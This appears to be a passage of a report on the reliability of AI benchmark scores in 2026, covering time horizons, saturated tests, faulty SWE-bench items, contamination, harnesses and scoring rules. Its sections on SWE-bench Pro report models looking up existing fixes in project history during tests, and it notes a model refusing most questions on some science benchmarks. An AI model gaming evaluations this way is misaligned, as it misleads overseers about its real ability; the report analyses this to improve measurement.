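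METR's revisions have had even larger effects. When it expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The measured trend since 2023 also became steeper, with the horizon doubling every 131 days instead of every 165. In March METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, and the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

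All these revisions were justified, since a suite without enough hard tasks can't measure strong models. But a score from one of these measures is incomplete without its version, and a graph that mixes versions may show apparent progress that comes from the change of test.

### Is a single figure worth having?

The best argument for a single figure is that it can outlast the tests behind it. A benchmark that was hard for GPT-4 is too easy for Fable 5, and GPT-4 would have scored close to zero on many of the tests in use today. Epoch can still place both on one scale by using the models released between them. Judging whether progress is speeding up requires a measure that covers several years, which no single benchmark can provide.

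Combining tests also reduces the effect of any single odd result. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored about as well as GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE, but not on Terminal-Bench. An average of several coding tests would have been less misleading than DeepSWE alone. Developers also choose which benchmarks appear in their launch posts, but not which ones Artificial Analysis or Epoch includes.

The argument against combining results is that AI ability is very uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's coding agents, working on their own, completed 79% of real research tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. An overall success rate would do little to help a researcher decide which of these tasks to hand over.

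The choice of tests also affects the combined figure. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that METR's time horizons, and forecasts based on them, greatly overstate the length of the tasks AI can do in real research. Benchmark designers need tasks with clear answers, which are less common in real work. He also says the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon on its own work grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

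OpenAI's figures allow a rough check of this. In October its agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. Applying METR's formula to these figures, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The October figure is far below the lowest of METR's three values for GPT-5.6 Sol, so Naam seems to be right about the level.

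The growth is less clear. The 50% horizon in this calculation doubles about every five months, which is not much slower than METR's trend. But the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, because the October curve is flatter. The same data could therefore support either Naam or the forecasters he criticises, depending on the success rate used.

Two points a month are too few for a reliable curve, and the 80% values lie far outside the range of task lengths used to estimate them. iXBT also reports OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the models improved. If staff gave the agents harder tasks, the figures understate the progress.

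METR accepts much of the criticism about the level. It says horizons probably differ between fields by several orders of magnitude, and agents do substantially worse when all of their work is scored, not just what a program can check. But it found similar exponential growth in the other fields it examined, so the trend in a single figure may apply to other work better than the figure itself does. A government can use the trend for early warning of rapid change, but a company deciding whether to give an agent a day's work should test the agent on that work.

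## Which evaluations have been superseded, and why?

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, was a standard item in launch reports until February 2026, when OpenAI, which had created it, stopped reporting it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the decision and recommends a harder test, SWE-bench Pro. By early July, OpenAI had withdrawn that recommendation after the audit it described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

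Mathematics tests have changed just as fast. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a set of very hard problems that Epoch AI corrected in June. By September, GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly all of them, and Epoch had begun testing models on problems that no mathematician had solved (*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026).

### Successions up to November 2026

The best dated record for most of the older tests is the list of 14 "legacy evaluations" in Artificial Analysis' methodology for version 5.0 of its Intelligence Index, the current version in November 2026. In the table, a dash marks an unconfirmed value, and "none" means the index has no later version of the same test.

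| Old test | Successor | Date | Reason | Declared by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | MMLU-Pro | – | – | – |
| MMLU-Pro | None | By Nov 2026 | – | Artificial Analysis |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | None | By Nov 2026 | – | Artificial Analysis |
| MATH-500 and AIME 2025 (mathematics problems) | None | By Nov 2026 | – | Artificial Analysis |
| LiveCodeBench (short programming problems) | None | By Nov 2026 | – | Artificial Analysis |
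| Humanity's Last Exam | HLE-Diamond | By Nov 2026 | – | Artificial Analysis |
| Terminal-Bench Hard and 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | By Nov 2026 | – | Artificial Analysis |
| τ²-Bench Telecom and τ³-Banking (customer service) | None | By Nov 2026 | – | Artificial Analysis |
| ARC-AGI-1 and 2 (visual puzzles) | ARC-AGI-3 | – | – | – |
| OpenAI's Standard evaluations (harmful requests) | Production Benchmarks | Before July 2026 | Saturation | OpenAI |
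| SWE-bench | SWE-bench Verified | Aug 2024 | Faulty items | OpenAI |
| SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | 23 Feb 2026 | Faulty items, contamination | OpenAI |
| SWE-bench Pro | None named | By 9 July 2026 | Faulty items | OpenAI |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, version 1 | Version 2 | 12 June 2026 | Faulty items | Epoch AI |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, version 2 | FrontierMath Erdős, in practice | Sept 2026 | Saturation | OpenAI |
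| HealthBench | HealthBench Professional | By 9 July 2026 | Noise ceiling | OpenAI |

A test can be put on the legacy list before it becomes too easy. Artificial Analysis moved to newer versions of Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierCode, although no model in OpenAI's September launch table had scored above 65% on Humanity's Last Exam or 54% on FrontierCode's Main set.

All six models in the September table scored between 92.6% and 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, so the test barely separates them. Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 95.3%, beat all three Claude models, yet it scored less than half as much as any of them on Terminal-Bench 4.0. MMLU-Pro probably had the same problem by April, when the best models scored about 90%, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, which is a weak source for the exact figures. On ARC-AGI-1, all five models with a score got either 97.5% or 98.5%.

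### Saturation: FrontierMath and its successor

*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) introduced a benchmark of hundreds of original problems written by expert mathematicians. In July 2025, Epoch added Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems, and kept 48 private. The hardest problems can take a specialist several days. A model submits a short Python function that returns its answer, and software compares the answer with the key.

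As of 16 July 2025, the best model on FrontierMath Tier 4, OpenAI's o4-mini, had solved three of 48 problems (6.3%), and most other leading models had solved none (Wolf, 2025, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*). GPT-5 Pro later solved six (13%), according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In September 2026 OpenAI reported 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, which matches 40 of the 41 private problems in version 2.

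Models clearly got much better at this kind of mathematics in those 14 months, but Epoch also changed the test. According to the change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch gave models ten times as many tokens per problem in November 2025 because they were increasingly running out. In January 2026, Epoch found that its grader had been rejecting a correct answer to one problem. Five model configurations, including GPT-5 Pro, had solved that problem without getting credit.

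Much larger corrections followed an AI-assisted review in May 2026, which flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. For version 2, Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 problems in Tier 4 and removed seven. If GPT-5.4 Pro had solved none of those seven, the removals alone would have raised its Tier 4 score from 38% to about 44%.

Version 2 scores are safer to compare with each other. OpenAI's table lists Opus 5 at 73.2%, GPT-5.6 Sol at 83.0%, and both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 at 87.8%. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Fable 5 was already leading when Epoch released the corrected set. That left only about five problems for later models to solve, and Astra solved four of them in less than three months.

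OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in version 1, with their solutions. Records set by OpenAI models therefore deserve scrutiny, but the evidence so far doesn't point to an unfair advantage. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had access to and 55% of the rest. Since Astra missed only one problem, it must have solved nearly all of those Epoch withheld from OpenAI.

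OpenAI uses the word "saturates" to describe Astra's result. Its launch post also quotes Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, who called it the "end of one era, start of another".

#### Open problems

Researchers can now turn to FrontierMath Erdős, a harder test than Tier 4, although Epoch didn't present it as a formal replacement. Its problems come from the many hundreds posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues them, chose 68 that he considered both difficult and mathematically significant from 652 open problems, according to *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026).

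The model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step of a proof. Nobody had solved the problems when Epoch built the set, so there was no answer key that could contain errors or leak into training data. The main remaining risk is that a Lean statement misstates the original problem. Epoch had AI write 18 of the 68 statements, and Bloom has since reviewed them.

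Each model gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%). GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 solved none, so scores on the new test can't be used to rank those four models. On the old test, Fable 5.1 scored almost five points higher than Sol.

The score depends heavily on the budget. Astra's two solutions cost $218 and $247, not far below the limit. In further attempts with more money and different set-ups, Epoch AI got Astra to solve three more problems, at $363 to $1,384 per solution. Those attempts don't count towards the benchmark score. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run.

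A low score may also mean that the model could not write the proof in Lean, even if it could have found the argument. An OpenAI model settled a different Erdős problem with an 18-page written proof. A later version in Lean ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked an advanced result, which had to be derived as well.

Open problems also get solved. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them through OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. Later models may learn these solutions in training, so Epoch leaves out any problem solved before a model's training data ends and compares all models on the rest.

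This keeps the comparison fair, but it also removes earlier successes from the score. If a future model has seen all 17 solutions, 51 problems remain, and Astra's score on those is zero. Anyone tracking progress over several years would also need to keep the original results.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* introduces another set of unsolved problems as a pilot. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) explains that this set groups problems into tiers of mathematical significance, with advice from an editorial board. The tiers could distinguish a model that solves a curiosity from one whose solution changes a field, which a count of solutions can't do.

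#### Building a new test from old failures

OpenAI replaced its saturated Standard evaluations with the Production Benchmarks. These draw on cases that its existing models handled badly, so those models were sure to have room to improve.

But a test made from one model's failures can make the next model look safer than it is. Suppose two models each mishandle 5% of sensitive conversations, with no overlap. On a test made from the first model's failures, the first would score 0% and the second 100%, although they are equally safe. The effect is not obvious in OpenAI's July results, where the GPT-5.6 models performed about as well as their predecessors except on gore. It would matter more if a new model did much better than its predecessor.

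### Faulty items: the two SWE-bench audits

Each SWE-bench problem comes from a real issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the issue description and the code from before the fix, but not the tests, which come from the developers' own change. Some tests check that the issue is gone, and others check that everything else still works.

OpenAI found the original SWE-bench unfair to models, so in 2024 it had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were the cause.

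It selected 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers examined each one, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4%, or 82 problems:

| Fault | Share of the 138 | Problems (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| The tests demand details that a correct solution doesn't need | 35.5% | 49 |
| The tests check for features that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
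| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |

One problem is to make a diagram tool take account of Python's type hints. The tests import `get_annotation`, a helper function the project's developers had written. The description doesn't mention that name, so a model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before the tests check its code.

One task with the second fault comes from a mathematics library. Its developers fixed three bugs in one change, and the tests cover all three, but the description given to the model mentions only the last. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed that bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

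OpenAI picked problems that a strong model found hard, so the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole set. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of all 500, though there may be others among the 362 that nobody re-examined.

Scale AI's SWE-bench Pro was supposed to be better. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes 731 public tasks in four programming languages and explains that CAIS adopted the test for its dashboard because models were approaching the limit of older ones. The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

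OpenAI then audited this test as well. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks, which OpenAI reviewed in two ways. AI agents inspected the code and ran tests, then a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the set). Separately, five engineers reviewed each task, which led to 249 being judged broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the set is broken.

Some tests in SWE-bench Pro reject correct solutions, as in SWE-bench Verified, while others check so little that an incomplete fix passes. The engineers chose the second fault as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents chose it for 4.1%.

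The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit of the whole set, which found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. OpenAI's estimate is much higher, but it covers all broken tasks, a broader category than unsolvable ones. Without the tasks whose main fault is a weak test, OpenAI's figures fall to about 23% and 25%, close to the top of the audit's range.

OpenAI says the same kind of mistake happened twice because programmers write such tests to check one particular change, not to accept every valid solution. They often write them after a long discussion that the model never sees. If this explanation is right, another benchmark drawn automatically from old code changes would probably have the same problem, which is why OpenAI now wants developers to write tasks specifically for testing models.

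### Contamination: what the models remembered

OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 of the problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them comes from Django, a framework for building websites. The tests require a new setting called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a setting with that name around version 4.1 or 4.2, and then implemented it.

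To look for further cases, OpenAI used an automated setup in which GPT-5 questioned Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and a chat version of GPT-5.2. GPT-5 received each problem with its solution and tests, and had 15 turns to get the other model to reveal the same information. One judge model rated how much each answer revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't disclosed too much itself.

All three models had memorized some of the problems or solutions. In the strongest example OpenAI published, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a problem's description and the exact fix when given only the problem's ID. GPT-5.2 gave the correct class, method and condition after seeing a fragment of another problem's description.

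The published example from Opus 4.5 is less convincing. The model reproduced a comment and four lines of code that the fix had removed from Astropy, an astronomy library. Those lines were in Astropy's public code before the fix, so Opus could have learned them without being trained on the solution or the benchmark.

Contamination of SWE-bench is hard to prevent. A developer could delete every copy of the benchmark from its training data and still leave in later versions of Django and Astropy and their release notes, which contain the answers. Removing those too would take away much of the information that makes the model useful to programmers.

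OpenAI's experiment shows that contamination occurred, but the published results don't include what share of the problems each model had memorized. OpenAI also reports that models are more likely to solve a problem they have seen in training. That is plausible, especially where the tests require a name that the problem doesn't state, but readers can't tell how many points contamination added to any score.

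SWE-bench Pro did better on this measure. The same procedure found fewer and milder cases, and no model could recite a complete solution.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied the fix from the project's history of changes. These models looked up the answer during the test, so this isn't contamination. It is also much easier to prevent than contamination, by removing the history and blocking the internet.

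### How high could a model score without the answers?

The audit of SWE-bench Verified allows a rough calculation of its noise ceiling. If the 82 faulty problems always reject correct work, a perfect programmer who had never seen the answers would get

$$\frac{500 - 82}{500} = 83.6\%$$

The best reported score in February, 80.9%, was about 13 problems below that limit. On its own, this would suggest that the leading models had little room left to improve on the test.

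But GPT-5.2's 31 successes show that models can sometimes pass the faulty problems. If all 31 are among the 82, a model that passed them and every sound problem would score 89.8%. GPT-5.2 plainly remembered something useful in the Django case. In others it may have guessed a likely name, since OpenAI accepts that a model might think of `get_annotation` unprompted. The highest score a model could get without remembering the answers is therefore between 84% and 90%, if the unaudited problems are sound.

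A model that scored 80.9% and passed 31 faulty problems would have solved only about 89% of the remaining 418. It would still have had real bugs left to fix, so bad tests can't fully explain the slowdown.

The gain from 74.9% to 80.9% corresponds to 30 problems, almost the same number as GPT-5.2's unexpected successes. Better memorization could in principle account for the whole gain. But older models may also have passed some faulty problems, so this casts doubt on the trend without proving that the models had stopped improving.

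SWE-bench Pro provides a harder test of the assumption:

| Tasks assumed to reject all correct work | Share | Implied ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| All those the engineers called broken | 34.1% | 65.9% |
| All those the agents called broken | 27.4% | 72.6% |
| The same two groups without the weak tests | 24.7% and 23.3% | 75.3% and 76.7% |
| Those the LessWrong audit called unsolvable | 15% to 24% | 76% to 85% |

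The reported 80.3% is above every ceiling based on OpenAI's audit. Either some broken tasks can be passed, or models had help.

There is some evidence that models pass some tasks by looking up the existing fix. Hyrax (2026), a company blog, reports that Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own models, found that Opus 4.8 at maximum effort had retrieved the fix in 63% of the tasks it passed. When Cursor removed the project history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, just below the ceilings that leave out the weak tests.

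That match may be partly luck, since Opus could also have failed some fair tasks. The score also fell less than one would expect from the 63%. Retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 points of the original score, but Opus lost only 14, so it could apparently solve about three-quarters of those tasks without looking up the answer.

A coding test's noise ceiling is less certain than the arithmetic suggests, but it is still useful as a warning. When a score exceeds the ceiling, the developer should examine how the model passed the faulty tasks before announcing a record.

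### HealthBench and its replacement

HealthBench is now more than a year old, and OpenAI believes that the best models are close to its noise ceiling. It recommends HealthBench Professional, which covers the ways clinicians use a model. The GPT-5.6 card gives these scores, adjusted for the length of the answers:

| Test | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
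| HealthBench | 57.7 | 56.5 | 57.0 | 57.0 | 55.8 |
| HealthBench Professional | 46.2 | 51.8 | 60.5 | 57.7 | 55.7 |

HealthBench scores have not improved since GPT-5 and barely differ between the expensive Sol and the cheap Luna. HealthBench Professional shows both the progress since GPT-5 and a clear gap between Sol and Luna. OpenAI adds that gains on the Professional version predicted gains on its other internal tests much better than gains on HealthBench did.

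HealthBench scores look flat partly because OpenAI adjusts them for length. Graders award points for each item on a list of criteria, so a longer answer has more chances to score. OpenAI therefore deducts 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points for answers shorter than that. Before the adjustment, GPT-5 scored 63.1 with answers averaging 2,904 characters, and Sol scored 7.5 points lower, at 55.6, with answers averaging 1,764.

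Correcting for length is sensible because padding doesn't help patients or doctors. But the correction makes nearly identical scores less direct evidence of a noise ceiling than they appear to be.

A ceiling of about 57 would also mean that more than 40% of the available points were out of reach for any model. This could be true if, for example, the criteria include points on which good doctors disagree. A ceiling is harder to believe for HealthBench Hard, a more difficult version, where the adjusted score fell from 34.7 for GPT-5 to 33.1 for Sol. Perhaps OpenAI's models got better at helping clinicians but not at answering the questions in the older test.

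An audit like those of SWE-bench would help settle this. If doctors examined the points that every model misses and found most of them unreasonable, the case for a noise ceiling would be strong. Until then, it makes sense to prefer the Professional version for tracking progress, but a flat HealthBench score could still be a sign that some kinds of health advice have stopped improving.

### Retired, dropped, reported from habit or still useful

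A superseded test can be in several different states, and some tests are in more than one.

OpenAI, which made SWE-bench Verified, no longer reports scores on it and has asked other developers to stop. Its September launch table for GPT-6 Astra includes no version of SWE-bench. The problems remain public, so anyone can still run them and advertise the result.

Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its index before OpenAI published its audit. An index can drop a test that its maker still supports, and it is unconfirmed whether Scale AI has repaired or withdrawn SWE-bench Pro.

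Developers also keep reporting some tests mostly from habit. OpenAI's September table still includes GPQA Diamond and ARC-AGI-1, although a customer can learn almost nothing from the differences between the leading models' scores on them. Keeping an old test in the table takes little effort, and a sudden drop in its score would show that something had gone wrong. But readers may take another score of 96% or 98% as evidence of progress. OpenAI handles HealthBench better in the GPT-5.6 card, where it reports every version "for completeness" and states which one it trusts.

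Other old tests are still useful for weaker models. FrontierMath Tier 4 can't show whether Astra's successor is better than Astra, but Opus 5 and Fable 5 score almost 15 points apart on it, and a developer of small models could use it to track progress for some time. Artificial Analysis also still runs Global-MMLU-Lite, a multilingual descendant of MMLU, outside its main index.

An old test can also show that a model lacks an ability. Suppose a small model scores 20% on SWE-bench Verified, failing 400 of the 500 problems. Going by OpenAI's audit, faulty tests can explain at most 82 of those failures, and contamination could only have raised the score. If the harness worked, the tester can conclude that the model is not ready to fix bugs unsupervised. A score of 85% would no longer show that a model is ready.

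## When can two reported scores be compared?

Two scores on the same benchmark may come from quite different tests, even when the benchmark is sound and current. They can be safely compared if the testers changed only the model, or if a reader can show that any other differences are too small to change the result.

### Harness: two results on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The model has to explore each game, work out the goal and plan its moves. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, had about 500 members of the public play the games. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who finished it. A model's score depends on both whether it finishes and how efficiently it plays.

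ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises the history when it gets too long. The table shows Astra's scores and the total cost of each run to the nearest $1,000:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
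|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Astra scored far higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. Effort changed its score by up to 45 points in the Standard harness but only about 3 in the Provider Adapter, so adding a fixed amount does not convert one kind of score into the other.

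OpenAI led with the 99.9% score and explained the harness in a footnote. Its launch table put that score next to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that with both models on the Standard harness, the comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%. That is still a very large improvement.

OpenAI had tried the same two changes on Sol in July, and they raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). If the changes had the same proportional effect on the 7.8%, Sol would score about 22%. The launch table also lists Claude Opus 5 at 30.2%, but The Next Web reports that Opus cleared every level in a harness built by Nvidia.

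OpenAI defends its harness by arguing that the official one handicapped Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI trains its models to use their earlier reasoning, and ChatGPT and Codex preserve it.

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The foundation also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with this harness. It defines artificial general intelligence as a system that can learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently.

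Both arguments are reasonable, but neither justifies comparing 99.9% with 7.8%. The Provider Adapter result is more useful to a developer who builds on OpenAI's API. The Standard result is better for ranking different companies' models, though its identical conditions will hurt a model that depends on its earlier reasoning more than one that takes good notes. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now distinguishes the two harnesses.

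Comparisons with human performance also need care, because a typical person would not necessarily score 100% even though people can solve all of the games. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public set.

Harnesses matter just as much in tests of ordinary work. MBABench 2.0 has 101 tasks that involve building financial models in spreadsheets. GPT-6 Astra completed 15.8% of them in Codex and 7.9% in ChatGPT, according to a list on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* page. Fable 5.1 completed 7.9% in Anthropic's Claude Code, which is half of Astra's score in Codex and the same as its score in ChatGPT.

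A model doesn't always score highest in its developer's own harness. On the older version of Agents' Last Exam, Claude Opus 4.7 completed 21.1% of the tasks in Cursor's agent but 13.8% in Anthropic's Claude Code, both at high effort, according to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*.

Limits on a run also affect the score. On the newer version of ExploitBench, Sol scored 5.5% with a limit of 300 turns and 11.5% when OpenAI loosened the limits. Astra's 39.0% is about seven times the first score and about 3.4 times the second.

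### Effort, coverage and cost: Agents' Last Exam

OpenAI claims a 5.5-point lead for GPT-6.2 Astra over Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, but Astra's score covers 122 tasks and Fable's covers 113. IBTimes UK reports that the effort settings also differed, with Astra at xhigh and Fable at its maximum, and that OpenAI puts Astra's cost per task at about 5% of Fable's.

The effect of the missing tasks depends on the two models' actual scores. Snorkel AI lists GPT-6 Astra at 73.1% with partial credit on the current version of the test. If OpenAI measured its reported 5.2-point gain from that score, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 78.3% and Fable 5.2 about 72.8%.

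The earlier estimate of 64.5% for GPT-6.2 Astra is therefore probably too low. It adds the gain to GPT-6 Astra's September score of 59.3%, which Snorkel AI lists for an older set of 147 tasks.

Fable's average over all 122 tasks would be 67.4% if it had scored zero on the nine missing tasks, and 74.8% if it had earned full marks on them. Astra would therefore lead by between 3.5 and 10.9 points.

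The missing tasks matter more if only fully completed tasks count. Snorkel AI lists pass rates of 47.5% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 46.9% for Fable 5.2, consistent with passing 58 of 122 tasks and 53 of 113. Fable would overtake Astra if it completed six of its nine missing tasks. At its usual rate it would complete about four, so the two models are practically level.

A pass rate can also cover only the hardest part of a test. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), which introduced the benchmark, reports an average full pass rate below 1% on the hardest tier. That figure averages many combinations of model and harness, so it doesn't contradict a score of 47.5% for one of the best models on a broader set of tasks.

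OpenAI ran Fable at maximum effort. This difference in effort should help Fable's score, but it also makes Fable look expensive. Mowshowitz calls what appears to be this chart comical and assumes there was no good reason to set Fable to max.

The two models have the same list price, $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so a twentyfold difference in cost must come mainly from the number of tokens each model uses and from discounts on repeated input. Both can vary a lot with effort and harness, so the 5% figure may not hold for a customer who runs Fable at a lower effort setting.

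A fairer method is to plot score against cost for every model and setting, and find the ones that no other beats on both measures. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models make up most of this group on its index, and the rest are from Anthropic and Meta. This independently supports OpenAI's general claim of lower costs, but not the 5% figure.

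### Partial and full credit: OSWorld 2.0

The scoring rule can determine which of two models ranks higher. Suppose every task in a test has ten parts. A model that gets nine parts right on every task scores 90% with partial credit, but 0% if only fully completed tasks count. Another model that completes six tasks in ten and gets no parts right on the rest scores 60% under both rules.

OSWorld 2.0 has 108 long computer tasks, which agents often partly complete. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports that the completion rate falls towards zero on the longest tasks while partial scores stay high.

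OpenAI lists Claude Opus 5 at 70.2% with partial credit, while Snorkel AI lists it at 44.3%, counting only tasks it fully completed within 500 steps. The scoring rule may not explain the whole gap, because OpenAI's figure covers only the tasks that work offline. If the two sets of tasks were the same, Opus would have earned an average of about 46% of the credit on the tasks it didn't finish.

GPT-6 Astra's 72.6% also includes partial credit. Comparing it with Opus 5's 44.3% would put Astra 28 points ahead, but the lead is 2.4 points when both models are scored on the same scale and the same offline tasks.

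Partial and full credit can also produce different rankings on the same leaderboard. On the current version of Agents' Last Exam, Snorkel AI lists GPT-6 Astra ahead of Opus 5.5 by 73.1% to 71.6% with partial credit. When only fully completed tasks count, Opus 5.5 leads by 43.4% to 42.6%, a difference of one task.

### Raw and adjusted scores: HealthBench Professional

OpenAI's length correction is milder on HealthBench Professional than on the original HealthBench. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI deducts 1.47 points instead of 2.99 for every 500 characters above 2,000:

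$$\text{adjusted score} = \text{raw score} - 1.47 \times \frac{\text{length} - 2000}{500}$$

GPT-5.6 Sol had a raw score of 64.1, with answers averaging 3,228 characters:

$$64.1 - 1.47 \times \frac{3228 - 2000}{500} = 64.1 - 3.6 = 60.5$$

If the answers averaged 1,000 characters, the formula would add 2.9 points.

The correction widens Sol's lead over GPT-5.5 from 6.9 points to 8.7, because Sol also writes shorter answers. But a reader who mixed the two kinds of score could get the direction of progress wrong. OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra gives an adjusted score of 63.4%, which is lower than Sol's raw 64.1 but higher than its adjusted 60.5. (OpenAI later corrected the HealthBench values in Astra's card, so even the adjusted comparison needs a date.)

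On the original HealthBench, GPT-5.1 has the highest raw score of the eight models in the card, 64.2, but its answers average 4,222 characters. After the correction, its score is the lowest, at 50.9.

The formula penalizes extra characters equally, whether they belong to a useful warning or to padding. OpenAI also doesn't tell the models about the deduction, so they can't shorten their answers to avoid it. A hospital that wants thorough answers might reasonably prefer the raw score. The GPT-5.6 card gives both scores and the average length, so readers can use either score. If a rival published only a raw score, readers couldn't adjust it for length.

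### Model version and safeguards

A model's name can cover more than one version. The "GPT-5.6 Sol" in OpenAI's September table is the version in the API, Codex and ChatGPT Work, while ordinary ChatGPT conversations use a slightly different one. OpenAI's cards report results for recent snapshots of its older models, so an old model's score may change from one card to the next.

A published score may also come from a version of the model that the public can't use. In 2025, critics accused Meta of reporting Llama 4 results from an internal build, according to The Next Web. Snorkel AI, an outside tester, warns that Anthropic may have served it less than the full version of Fable 5 during its test, in which case Snorkel's published score is too low.

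Safeguards cause further problems, because testers have to decide what to do when a model refuses or another model answers in its place. Fable's results alone show four approaches:

| Test | Treatment of Fable |
|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | The leaderboard excluded the tasks on which a fallback model answered |
| HealthBench Professional | OpenAI let Opus 5 answer when Fable 5.1 refused |
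| GeneBench Pro, LifeSciBench and MedChemBench | OpenAI left Fable out because it refuses most of the questions |
| ExploitGym and ScreenSpot-Pro | OpenAI used scores from Mythos, which has fewer safeguards |

Each approach can be sensible, but they measure different things. The Mythos scores are closer to the underlying model's ability than to what a Fable customer gets, while the HealthBench score is closer to the customer's experience but includes another model's work.

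On HealthBench Professional, Fable 5.1 scored 58.1%, Fable 5 scored 60.9%, and Opus 5 scored 56.4%. The fallback to Opus may explain part of the drop from Fable 5. But if Fable 5.1 is otherwise as good as Fable 5, and the refused questions are of average difficulty, Opus would have had to answer about 60% of the questions to account for the whole drop, so something else probably contributed.

### Sampling error

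Even with all the conditions matched, a score depends partly on luck. A benchmark's tasks are a sample of the work it represents, and a model may succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next. The standard error is the typical size of the resulting error. For a pass-or-fail test with *n* tasks, one run each and a true success rate *p*, it is:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks, so the score of a model with a true success rate of 60% has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 66), or about 6 percentage points. The 95% margin is about twice that, or 12 points either way.

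Artificial Analysis runs each of these tasks three times. Repeats reduce the luck in individual attempts, but not the luck in which tasks the benchmark's designers chose. With *k* runs per task:

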